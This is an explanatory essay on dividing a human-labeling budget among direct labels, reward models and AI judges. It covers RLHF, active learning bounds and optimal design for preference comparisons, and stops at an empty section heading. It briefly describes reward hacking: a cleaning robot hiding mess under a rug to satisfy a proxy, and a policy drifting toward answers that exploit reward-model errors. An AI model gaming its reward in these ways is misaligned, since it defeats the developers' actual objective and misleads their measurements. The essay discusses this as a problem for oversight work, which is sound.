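# How to divide a fixed budget of human judgments between direct labels and AI judges

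## What can a human judgment be spent on?

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge outputs, for example by picking the better of two chatbot answers or marking a single answer acceptable or not. Each such judgment is a human label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the price of a label at about one dollar to more than ten, compared with less than a cent for the same judgment from a language model. A widely used system produces far more text than anyone could pay people to read, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide what each label is for. A label can be used directly for training or measurement. It can help build an AI judge, a language model that gives verdicts in place of a person, which then labels many thousands of further outputs. It can also be used to check verdicts that the judge has already given.

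AI safety researchers have treated this as a problem of oversight for a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined scalable oversight as the problem of getting safe behavior from a system when its developers have only limited access to the true objective. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. Developers instead use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt shows on the floor, and a robot can do well on those by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper suggests stretching a "limited oversight budget" by checking the true objective a few times and an imperfect proxy often. It also identifies the subtask of learning when the proxy is valid, which comes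 up whenever people work with AI judges.

The 2016 problem becomes one of dividing a budget if the expert's label takes the place of the true objective and the AI judge takes the place of the proxy. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) interpret the definition this way, as a quantitative problem of reducing the cost of good supervision. Their example is an AI system that writes complex software. Only expensive specialists can tell secure code from subtly insecure code, so the number of their labels a model needs matters a good deal.

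### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known use of human labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games, where training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of play. Paying people to score all of it was impractical, so contractors compared pairs of video clips instead. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and a typical comparison took three to five seconds. A second network learned to predict the contractors' choices, and its predictions supplied the agent's reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

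In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, and their sequence of steps became standard. Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The labelers then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the developers trained a reward model to score answers in line with those rankings. In the last step, the language model (called the policy from here on) answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels and was trained on the reward model's scores, so this step used human judgment only indirectly.

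The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response has an underlying score r, and that a person who compares responses A and B prefers A with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. A reward model fitted this way can rank answers, but estimating what share of them a person would accept requires further labels to find the cutoff score.

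A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the training procedure computes the probability that the current scores give to the person's choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer had a 73% chance under the model, and rises to 1.31, with a larger correction, if it had a 27% chance. Minimizing the average loss is maximum-likelihood estimation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, shows that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, the task reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

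The number of comparisons in a dataset can overstate how much information it contains. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated, so these 36 carry less information than 36 comparisons on different prompts. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they grouped the pairs from each prompt instead.

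In the final step, the policy trains to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The reward model is a stand-in fitted to limited data, so without the penalty the policy can drift toward responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. For a related reason, developers prefer to collect comparisons on-policy, meaning on responses sampled from the current version of the policy, since different models write differently. Lambert calls this an important assumption of the field but concedes that the need for it is not well documented.

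### Reward models and AI judges

To set up an AI judge, a developer gives a general-purpose language model instructions for judging and asks for a verdict. One influential prompt, which Lambert reproduces from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the model to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy and to ignore their order and length. The model must briefly explain its judgment, then name a winner or a tie. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) also lists numerical scores and written critiques as possible verdicts.

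A new reward model is useless until people have labeled comparisons for it. A prompted judge can give verdicts without any labels, but the developer doesn't initially know how often they are right, so much of the money spent on people goes to measuring the judge's errors and correcting for them. The distinction is less clear in practice, because some developers also train their judges, and many use a judge's verdicts to train the policy where they would once have used a reward model.

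### The uses of one label

When an expert compares two answers and picks one, the developer can train the policy directly on that choice. Direct preference optimization, which Liu and colleagues cover at length, does this without a separate reward model. Each judgment used this way provides one training example with none of an AI judge's errors.

The same choice can serve as a seed label, which helps train or calibrate a reward model or judge that then labels further items. The 33,000 ranked prompts behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models were seed labels. Each seed label has some influence on every later verdict, so its value depends on how many verdicts will follow and how much the judge still has to learn.

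Calibration is a more modest use of seed labels. It changes how the developer reads the judge's scores without changing the judge. If people agree with only 70% of the verdicts the judge gives with 90% confidence, the developer can treat 90% confidence as 70%. This helps when a decision depends on the judge's stated confidence, such as which items are doubtful enough to send to a person. It does not make the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones.

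A spot check is a human label on an item that the AI judge has already judged, used to learn about the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these labels to estimate the judge's accuracy separately on correct and incorrect answers, because accepting incorrect answers raises the final score and rejecting correct ones lowers it. *Metric Match* (2026) aims to pick the few texts whose human scores best show how closely the judge's scores track human scores across the whole collection.

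Last, the developer can hold the label back for validation and use it to choose between two prompts for the judge, or to decide when to stop training. This spending is easy to forget. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of their comparisons, about 37%, for each of their reward predictors, in order to tune the safeguards against overfitting. Mallen and Belrose charge validation labels to the budget along with training labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), which deals with groups of judges, writes the budget as a sum:

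n_H = n_S + n_M + n_V.

Here n_S labels are used to build or rank the candidate panels, n_M to fit the rule that combines the judges' verdicts, and n_V to choose among the results. In the experiments, another block of labels, not counted in the sum, is used to audit the choice. The blocks are kept separate because if a developer tries twenty prompts on the same hundred labels and keeps the best one, its score is partly luck, and the developer can only measure how much with fresh labels.

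### Measuring and training

The value of a label also depends on whether the goal is measurement or training. Measurement involves estimating one number, such as the share of a model's answers that are acceptable, while training involves fitting a function that has to be right on items nobody has labeled.

If people label n randomly drawn answers to estimate the share p of all answers that are acceptable, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,000 labels and a true share of 80%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 points either way. Four times as many labels would halve both. Neither the difficulty of the subject nor the size of the model appears in the formula. No comparably general rule gives the number of labels needed for training, which depends on the task, what the model can already do, and which items people label.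 Labeling an answer that the model already classifies correctly and confidently adds little to training, but in a simple random sample that label counts as much as any other toward the estimate of p.

A developer choosing items to label for training can seek out strange and difficult ones. The plain average of the resulting labels would then describe those items and be a poor guide to ordinary use.

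The judge's errors also affect measurement and training differently. Suppose the judge favors long answers. In measurement, the developer can use spot checks to estimate how much this bias inflates the total, then subtract the excess. But a policy trained on the same verdicts will learn to write long answers. Subtracting a constant from every reward won't prevent this, because it doesn't change the differences between scores, which is where the preference for length lies.

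Ouyang and colleagues kept training and evaluation separate. They took their test prompts from customers who were absent from the training data. They also instructed labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A training label would therefore have been the wrong label for the evaluation, even if the same contractor had supplied both.

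### A budget of $20,000

To make the choices easier to compare, suppose a developer has $20,000 and an assistant whose answers are either acceptable or not. This is a small budget for the industry, where Lambert counts a data contract of about $500,000 among the smaller ones. An expert label costs $10, toward the upper end of Lambert's range. An AI verdict costs $0.10, so the cost ratio (the price of a verdict divided by the price of a label) is 0.01. The $0.10 is a cautious assumption compared with Lambert's figure of under a cent, and it leaves room for a strong model that reasons at length before it answers. The judge's agreement rate (the share of items on which its verdict matches the expert's) is 85% for both good and bad answers.

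Spent directly, the money buys 2,000 labels. Spent on the judge alone, it buys 200,000 verdicts. Every mixture of m labels and n verdicts that uses up the budget satisfies

10m + 0.10n = 20,000,

so each label given up pays for 100 verdicts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) poses the measuring problem under a constraint of this form: choose m and n so that the error of the final estimate is as small as possible.

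The judge alone is not accurate enough for measurement. If 800 of every 1,000 answers are acceptable, it passes 680 of those and 30 of the 200 bad ones, so the measured share is 71%. Buying 200,000 verdicts makes that figure very precise, but it is still nine points too low. Lambert describes human data as noisy with little bias and AI data as the reverse, and more data averages out noise but does not reduce bias. A developer who knew that the judge is right 85% of the time could correct the error with a little algebra, but in practice learning that number takes spot checks, which cost $10 each. For training, the same judge gets roughly one verdict in seven wrong, and only experiments can settle whether 200,000 such verdicts are more useful than 2,000 clean labels.

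In the example, the expert's label counts as the truth. But experts make mistakes and disagree with one another, which becomes harder to ignore when the model starts to surpass the people who rate it.

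## When does choosing which examples to label save labels?

In active learning, the labels people have already given determine which items they label next. In passive learning, the usual alternative, people label a random sample. The theory compares the two by label complexity, the number of labels each needs to reach a given accuracy, and doesn't count the unlabeled items each uses. That suits AI developers fairly well, because they have plenty of unlabeled answers. The theory covers only training, not measurement.

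### A cutoff on a line

Suppose a reward model scores every answer, and an expert would accept all answers above some cutoff and reject the rest. The developer wants to find that cutoff. If the developer places the answers by rank on a line from 0 to 1, a cutoff misplaced by 0.01 gets 1% of them wrong.

If the expert labels n random answers, those answers lie roughly 1/n apart, and the cutoff is somewhere between the highest rejected answer and the lowest accepted one. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε labels, or about 100 for an error of 1%. Most of those labels are wasted because they could have been inferred from earlier ones.

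Binary search avoids the waste. The expert labels the middle answer, and if it is acceptable, the cutoff must lie in the lower half. The expert then labels the middle answer of that half. Each label halves the remaining range, so the search needs log2(1/ε) labels, rounded up, which is seven for ε = 0.01. For an error of 0.01%, binary search needs 14 labels, while random labeling needs about 10,000. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still uses this problem as its standard example of what active learning can gain.

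### Candidate sets and disagreement regions

Binary search needs items that lie on a line. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a more general method in 1989, now called disagreement-based active learning. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) describes this method and then adds a cheap second labeler. The developer first fixes a class of possible classifiers, such as all cutoffs on the line. The candidates are the classifiers in this class that the labels so far have not ruled out. Unlabeled items arrive one at a time. If all the candidates classify an item the same way, the developer records that classification without paying for a label. If they differ, the item lies in the disagreement region and a person labels it. The label rules out the candidates that got the item wrong, which shrinks the disagreement region.

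On the line, the disagreement region is the gap between the highest rejected and lowest accepted answers. If the cutoff is near the middle, about nine of the first 100 answers fall inside the gap when they arrive, and about 18 of the first 10,000. The method uses slightly more labels than binary search because it requests a label for any answer that falls in the gap rather than looking for the midpoint. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, call such methods non-aggressive, meaning that people label every item that is in any real doubt, not only the most doubtful one.

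How quickly the region shrinks depends on a quantity called the disagreement coefficient, θ, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007. Let h* be the best classifier in the class and ν its error rate, which has been zero so far. Consider all the classifiers that differ from h* on at most a share r of items. Each differs from it only a little, but they may do so in different places, and together their disagreements can cover much more than r. The coefficient is the worst ratio between the two:

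θ = max over r ≥ ν + ε of P(some classifier within r of h* disagrees with h* on x) / r.

For cutoffs, the classifiers within r of the best one are the cutoffs up to r above or below it. Their disagreements cover 2r of the line, so θ = 2. If the expert instead accepts only answers in a narrow band somewhere on the line, any other narrow band differs from the true one on very few answers. But such bands could lie anywhere, so together they cover the whole line. The probability that some of them disagree on a random answer is then 1, and θ reaches its maximum, 1/(ν + ε). Selection helps little at first in this problem, because labeling a rejected answer reveals almost nothing about where the band is.

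The other quantity in the theory is the VC dimension, d, which measures the complexity of the class as the largest number of items it can label in every possible combination. Cutoffs have d = 1, and linear classifiers on 99 features have d = 100. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) shows that without noise, the disagreement region halves roughly every θd labels. Reaching error ε then takes about θd log(1/ε) labels, compared with about d/ε for random sampling.

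### What noise does to the gain

A single wrong label can make a binary search fail. If the expert mistakenly rejects the middle answer, the search moves to the wrong half and never returns to the correct one. When each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, all seven labels are right only 13% of the time.

Repeating labels solves this if the errors are independent. A majority vote of 25 such labels is wrong less than 1% of the time, so 175 labels can replace seven error-free ones, and the total still grows only with log(1/ε). But repetition doesn't help when a classifier is too simple to match the experts' verdicts, and it helps much less when the experts are split almost evenly. The theory therefore also covers the agnostic setting, which assumes nothing about where errors come from. The best classifier in the class has error ν, and the aim is to find one with error at most ν + ε.

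In that setting, random sampling needs on the order of

d(ν + ε)/ε²

labels. For disagreement-based learning, *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) gives the standard bound as

θd(ν²/ε² + log(1/ε)).

The algorithm also has to change, because one mistake is no longer a reason to discard a candidate classifier. In the version by Dasgupta and colleagues, the computer fits two classifiers for each new item, one that must accept it and one that must reject it. Both must also match the verdicts inferred earlier. If one fits the data much worse, the developer can safely infer the other's verdict. If they fit about equally well, a person labels the item. The method never needs many more labels than random sampling would.

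The ν² in the bound comes from multiplying the number of items needed by the share that must be labeled, both of which grow with ν. When the best classifier is wrong on a share ν of items, another classifier can be wrong just as often and still differ from it on up to 2ν of them. Telling two such classifiers apart takes many labels, so the disagreement region stops shrinking once it covers roughly θν of all items. When ν is large compared with ε, learning takes about dν/ε² items. The developer needs labels for a share θν of these, or about θdν²/ε² labels.

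Take a linear classifier with d = 100 and a target of ε = 0.05, and suppose that even the best such classifier disagrees with a quarter of human choices, so ν = 0.25. That much disagreement is plausible when people are comparing two decent answers. Ignoring constants, random sampling needs

100 × 0.30 / 0.0025 = 12,000 labels,

and disagreement-based learning needs

100 × (25 + 3) × θ = 2,800θ.

The gain is a little over fourfold if θ is close to 1, and about twofold if θ is 2. θ can't exceed 1/0.30, or about 3.3, so the worst case is roughly 9,300 labels. Without noise, the same target would take 2,000 random labels or 300θ chosen ones.

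The effect of noise is clearer when the target error is smaller. At ε = 0.01, the noisy problem takes 260,000 random labels or 63,000θ chosen ones, still a ratio of about four. The noiseless problem takes 10,000 or 460θ, a ratio of about 22, which keeps growing as ε falls. With noise, the ratio levels off near 1/ν. These figures are useful for comparing the strategies, but they are a poor guide to how many labels to order because the formulas omit constants. For a large neural network, d is so big that the formulas give more labels than any developer could buy.

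### Could a better algorithm escape the limit?

In the worst case, choosing which examples to label does not save labels. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that for any ν below one half, some data distributions force every active learner to use on the order of ν²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened this bound to dν²/ε² for ν up to 1/4 and ε no more than half of ν.

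Their proof uses d items that the class can label in every combination. One is very common and has an obvious label. The others are rarer, and their labels are close to coin flips. With the numbers above, the common item makes up 30% of the data, and each of the other 99 gets its more likely label 64% of the time. People have to label each of those 99 dozens of times to find out which label is more likely, and the labels for one item give no information about the others. An active learner can save labels only by skipping the common item. Random sampling on the same kind of data needs on the order of dν/ε² labels, so the saving is again a factor of ν.

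For nearly two decades, the general guarantees fell short of this limit by a factor such as θ. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) sums up the earlier view that, with arbitrary noise, active learning can't in general do much better than passive learning. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, then removed the extra factor from the leading term with a new algorithm. Every class of classifiers now has a guaranteed gain when there is noise, by a factor proportional to ν. In the worked example, the leading term falls from 2,500θ labels to about 2,500. A gain of about fourfold is therefore achievable in principle, and it is the most anyone can promise without knowing more about the noise.

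### Noise that fades away from the boundary

Human judgment is usually more orderly than 99 unrelated coin flips. Experts tend to agree about very good and very bad answers and to waver over the ones in between. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (2007), worked out what active learning can gain from this pattern. They assume that, near the cutoff c, the chance that an answer at position x gets a positive label satisfies

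|P(positive at x) − 1/2| ≈ |x − c|^(κ−1).

With κ = 1, the probability jumps at the cutoff, for example from 20% to 80%. With κ = 2, it passes through 50% in a straight line, which the paper suggests is the most likely case in practice. Larger values of κ flatten the curve, so labels are close to coin flips over a wider range.

For κ above 1, the error in excess of the best achievable falls with the number of labels n at the rate n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) for active learning and n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) for random sampling. Ignoring constants again, an excess error of 0.01 takes the following numbers of labels:

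| κ | Active learning | Random sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 460 | 2,150 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 2.5 |

The ratio is ε^(−1/κ), so it grows without limit as the developer asks for more accuracy. Heavy noise at the boundary does less damage here because mistakes there matter little. If 49% of experts would accept an answer, accepting it is almost as good as rejecting it. Castro and Nowak's formulas for problems with many features give the same ratio, though both label counts rise steeply.

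Dasgupta and colleagues simulated both kinds of noise using 10,000 items on a line with a cutoff, repeating each experiment 20 times. When wrong labels were spread evenly over the line, their algorithm requested exponentially fewer labels than there were items. When the same overall noise rate was concentrated near the cutoff, the saving was only polynomial. Evenly spread noise is easier because the probability of a positive label still jumps at the cutoff, as it does with κ = 1.

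The Bradley-Terry model implies κ = 2 for comparisons, because its curve has a slope of 1/4 per point of score difference where it crosses 50%. If people choose this way and the reward model can represent their preferences, careful selection could far exceed the fourfold limit at high accuracy.

Real preferences may not be this tidy. Some readers want brief answers and others want detail, so labelers can split on a whole category of prompts even when the two responses differ greatly. Ties are another problem. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) studies regions where several labels are nearly equally good. The best policy is to skip these regions, because the choice of label there matters little, but an active learner can't reliably recognize them. The paper finds that when items are spread almost uniformly, significant gains come only from regions where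 the right label is clear.

### Sampling bias

Few developers run the disagreement-based algorithm on large models because it requires fitting two classifiers for every unlabeled item. The common shortcut is uncertainty-targeted labeling, which asks people to label the items whose predicted probability under the current model is closest to 50%. It resembles binary search and is easy to implement, but the guarantees above don't cover it. Castro and Nowak noted that practical active learners often did well with a few labels but then fell behind random sampling as the number of labels grew, apparently because the first labels had misled them.

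An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 10:

- 45% of answers score below 2, and all of them are bad.
- 5% score about 3 and are good, perhaps because the reward model undervalues short answers.
- 2% score about 5 and are bad.
- 48% score above 8 and are good.

The best cutoff lies between 2 and 3 and gets only 2% of answers wrong. If the developer starts with ten random labels, there is about a 48% chance that all ten come from the two large groups. In that case, the first estimate of the cutoff is near 5, so people label the answers closest to it, which are bad, and the cutoff moves up to about 6.5. After that, the most uncertain answers are always those scoring about 5 or just above 8. Every new label agrees with the cutoff, nobody labels the good answers near 3, and the error stays at 5% however large the budget. Statisticians call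 this method inconsistent because it can fail to reach the best classifier even with unlimited labels.

To fix this, Beygelzimer and colleagues propose choosing items at random with unequal probabilities. An item's probability p of being sent to a person is higher when the remaining candidate classifiers' predictions for it are more spread out. Each label counts 1/p times in training, so an answer with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar ones that nobody labeled. The weighted error is an unbiased estimate of the true error, and if p never falls below some minimum, the method eventually finds the best classifier in the class. In the invented example, a minimum of 10% would bring some of the good answers near 3 into the training data, with enough weight to move the cutoff.

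Small labeling probabilities can make the estimate erratic because a few labels carry a lot of weight. Under the paper's simplest guarantee, the method could need up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, where p is the minimum probability. At p = 10%, that is 200 times as many. This is a worst-case bound, and the method did far better in the paper's experiments.

In those experiments, they labeled the first tenth of each training set and fitted ten decision trees to resampled versions of it. They then used the disagreement among the trees to set each later item's probability of being labeled, with a minimum of 10%. They compared this method with an ordinary learner that received every label.

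| Dataset | Labels used | Error with chosen labels | Error with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40.0% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| Spambase | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Pima | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| Letter | 75.0% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| Yeast | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

Accuracy held up reasonably well, and the label savings ranged from a factor of 1.2 on Yeast to 2.5 on Adult, the census data. The apparent improvement on Pima amounts to about seven cases in a test set of 230, which could easily be chance. A more serious weakness is that the table doesn't include a learner trained on a random sample as large as the selected one. On Adult, 1,600 random labels might have done about as well as all 4,000. So the experiment is good evidence that weighted selection did little harm to accuracy, but weaker evidence that the savings came from selection.

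### Cold start

The experimenters had a good reason to label the first tenth in full. A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases it will get wrong until it has been trained on a reasonable range of them. This cold-start problem is worst when the important cases are rare. If 1% of an assistant's answers contain a particular dangerous error, and the model's predictions don't yet help find them, people will label about 100 answers on average before finding one. At $10 a label, that is $1,000 of a $20,000 budget. If the error occurs in only one answer per thousand, finding the first example would cost about $10,000.

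The narrow band on the line is a small version of the same problem. When Dasgupta and colleagues ran their algorithm on bands, it requested every label for an initial period whose length was roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the share of items inside the band. Only after that did it request labels less often. In one run, with a band covering 20% of the line and 10% of labels wrong, it requested 2,141 labels for 10,000 items. The early requests were spread over the whole line, and the later ones were concentrated near the edges of the band.

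The developer needs fewer labels if they can get an example of the rare error another way, such as from a user's complaint. Once they know one point inside the band, they can find its edges with two binary searches.

### Outliers and coin flips

A model can be uncertain about an item because it has more to learn, but also because the item is strange or has no clear answer. A garbled prompt in a mixture of languages may get a prediction close to 50% and be sent to an expert for labeling, even though users rarely send anything like it. Predicting it correctly barely changes the model's overall error, and the label costs as much as any other.

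Items on which experts are evenly split are harder to deal with, because labeling them doesn't remove the uncertainty. The model's prediction should still be close to 50% after a thousand labels, so a rule that looks for such predictions will keep choosing the same kind of item. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this behavior "noise-seeking" and describes it as common in active learning. Its algorithm lets the classifier abstain on items whose true label is close to a coin flip, which takes exponentially fewer labels than active learning without that option, but the developer has to accept a classifier that gives no verdict on some of the hardest items.

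### Labels chosen for another model

Labels often outlast the model they were collected for. A random sample still represents the same population after the model is replaced, but a targeted sample is concentrated where the old model was uncertain. If the new model relies on different features of the text, it may be uncertain about kinds of examples that people barely labeled, while hundreds of labels sit near the old model's decision boundary, which no longer matters.

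Weighting helps here too. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that a developer who knows each item's probability of selection knows exactly how biased the sample is, and can use the inverse probabilities to estimate a classifier's error without bias. The estimate may still be imprecise. If only 30 labels fall in the region where the new model is weak, giving each a weight of ten adds no information about that region.

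The developer also has to record each item's selection probability when choosing the items, because it can be difficult to reconstruct later. A rule that always takes the most uncertain items gives every other item a probability of zero, and no weighting can correct for those exclusions. Reserving part of the budget for a random sample avoids this, but some of those labels will go to items the current model already gets right.

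## Which comparisons reveal most about a reward model?

Optimal design is a branch of statistics for choosing, before collecting data, the measurements that will make the final estimates most precise. It requires a model of how the answers arise, such as the Bradley-Terry model for human comparisons. A developer can use that model to calculate how much a label on any pair of responses would add to the precision of the estimates before paying for the label.

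### The information in a comparison

Suppose a reward model scores each response as a weighted sum of d features, such as its length and the number of sources it cites. The weights θ are unknown. For two responses A and B, let z be the list of differences between their features. The score difference is then θᵀz, and the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers A is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀz)).

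Write y = 1 if the person picks A and y = 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the weights is (y − p)z. At the true weights this derivative averages zero, and its variance is p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Statisticians call that variance the Fisher information. Information from independent labels adds up, so a set of comparisons has the information matrix

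M = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

With enough labels, the inverse of M approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. The diagonal of M⁻¹ gives the variance of each weight, and zᵀM⁻¹z gives the variance of the predicted score difference for any pair. M depends only on the features and the predicted preferences, not on the labels, so the developer can choose the comparisons before they are labeled.

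In each term of the sum, zzᵀ is large when the responses differ a lot, and p(1 − p) is large when people would disagree about which is better. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a pair with an obvious winner to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result gives little information about how strong either player is.

### Why a 92-to-8 split beats an even one

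The two parts have opposing effects, as an example with a single feature shows. Let the feature's true weight be 1, so the feature difference z is also the score difference.

| Difference z | Predicted split | Information z²p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5–47.5 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 62–38 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73–27 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92–8 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 98–2 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 99.8–0.2 | 0.089 |

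A label gives the most information where z × tanh(z/2) = 2, at about z = 2.4. One label there gives about as much information as 176 labels at z = 0.1.

Comparisons between near-identical responses reveal little because the prediction for them hardly depends on the weight. If the weight were 2 instead of 1, the predicted share at z = 0.1 would rise from 52.5% to 55%. With a hundred labels, the standard error is five points, which is too large to distinguish the two weights. At z = 2.4, the share would rise from 92% to 99%, and a hundred labels would probably be enough to detect the difference.

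Uncertainty-targeted labeling would start with the top row of the table, where a label is worthless. But with several features, an even split can also arise because large differences cancel out, for instance when one answer is much clearer and the other is much better sourced. A label on that pair is very informative about how people trade clarity against sourcing. The predicted probability is 50% both for that pair and for two near-copies, but the information matrix distinguishes them because it includes the size and direction of z.

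The same pattern appears in dose-response experiments, such as the example in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) of beetles exposed to different doses of a poison. The best design for ordinary linear regression puts half the measurements at each end of the range, but for logistic regression the best doses lie inside the range if it is wide enough. This is because a dose that kills every beetle gives almost no information about the slope of the curve.

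### Three criteria and one theorem

With more than one feature, M is a matrix, and the developer needs a single number to compare one set of comparisons with another. Three choices are common:

- A D-optimal design maximizes det(M), which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights.
- An A-optimal design minimizes trace(M⁻¹), the sum of the variances of the weights.
- A G-optimal design minimizes the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z over all pairs of interest, which is the variance of the least certain prediction.

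The D- and A-criteria can rank the same sets of comparisons differently. Suppose one set estimates two weights with a variance of 1 each, and another estimates them with variances of 0.1 and 5, with the estimates uncorrelated in both cases. The second set is better under the D-criterion, because the product of its variances is 0.5 instead of 1. The first is better under the A-criterion, because its variances sum to 2 instead of 5.1. Shen and colleagues chose D-optimality because it doesn't require inverting M, as A-optimality does, or specifying which predictions matter, as G-optimality does.

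Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that two of the criteria have the same optimal designs for linear regression with equal noise in every measurement. Let π(z) be the share of measurements that go to z, and let M = Σ π(z)zzᵀ. Under their theorem, as restated in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024), a design that maximizes det(M) also minimizes the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z, and that minimum is exactly d, the number of features.

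The average of zᵀM⁻¹z over the design equals d, so its maximum is at least d. The same quantity measures how quickly log det(M) grows when z gets a larger share. If zᵀM⁻¹z were above d for some z, giving that z more weight would raise the determinant, so no z has a value above d at the D-optimal design.

With n measurements, the variance of the worst prediction is d/n times that of a single measurement, which is as good as measuring every item directly n/d times. The same result holds for comparisons if each z is first multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). In large samples, the model then predicts the split on every pair in the pool at least as precisely as if n/d people had compared that pair. The $20,000 budget from the earlier example buys 2,000 expert labels. With 20 features, those labels would be as good as 100 experts on each pair, for a standard error of at most five percentage points, whether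 the pool held a thousand pairs or a million. This assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those 20 features.

The theorem also implies that the developer needs at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct comparisons for an optimal design, where d is the number of features. For 20 features the limit is 210, so experts would answer each question about ten times on average.

Random sampling has no such guarantee. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example in which only one question in the pool carries information about a certain feature. If the pool holds 10,000 questions, a random sample of 2,000 drawn with replacement has an 82% chance of missing that question, while an optimal design includes it often. The drawback is that people spend time on a feature that users may rarely encounter. A G-optimal design limits the worst prediction error, but a developer who cares about average quality, or who wants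 to measure the model, might use those labels on other questions.

### Carrying the method over to language models

Just before its output, a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, called last-layer features. A reward model is often a weighted sum of these features, and the developer can compute M from them. Adding one comparison to a set multiplies det(M) by 1 + p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z, so the next D-optimal choice is the pair with the largest factor. A pair that resembles earlier ones has a small zᵀM⁻¹z and therefore ranks lower.

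Mukherjee and colleagues tested a design of this kind on 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dialogue data, each with two answers. After 300 comparisons, it ranked answers as well as the closest competing methods, including random selection, did after 1,000. However, the labels were simulated using a preference model fitted to the real ones, and the team compressed the text to 36 features. The simulated labels therefore followed exactly the kind of rule the method assumes, so the threefold saving is probably closer to the best case than to a typical result.

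In a harder case, Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on helpfulness and harmlessness data, with text from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. A small neural network computed the reward and learned new features after each batch of labels. The D-optimal rule used only the network's last layer. It needed fewer labels than the other rules, and its results varied less from run to run. It also did better with smaller batches. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so they were again cleaner than human ones.

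All the rules improved when the two responses could come from different prompts, and the uncertainty-based rule improved most. A reward model can score answers to unrelated questions, but a person asked whether a recipe is better than a legal summary may not give a meaningful answer.

The last layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 4,096 features, and that of the 70-billion version has 8,192, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey of RLHF. With 2,000 labels and 4,096 features, M has no inverse and n/d is below one, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Developers can make M invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, or they can compress the features, which may discard what people care about. They can also estimate uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models instead.

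The features also shift if the developer trains the whole network instead of only the final weights. A comparison that filled a gap under the old features may be redundant under the new ones. According to the survey, researchers have not fully studied how well such local approximations work for deep reward models. Retraining after every batch keeps M up to date, but the comparisons people have already labeled were chosen using the old features.

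### The design depends on the answer

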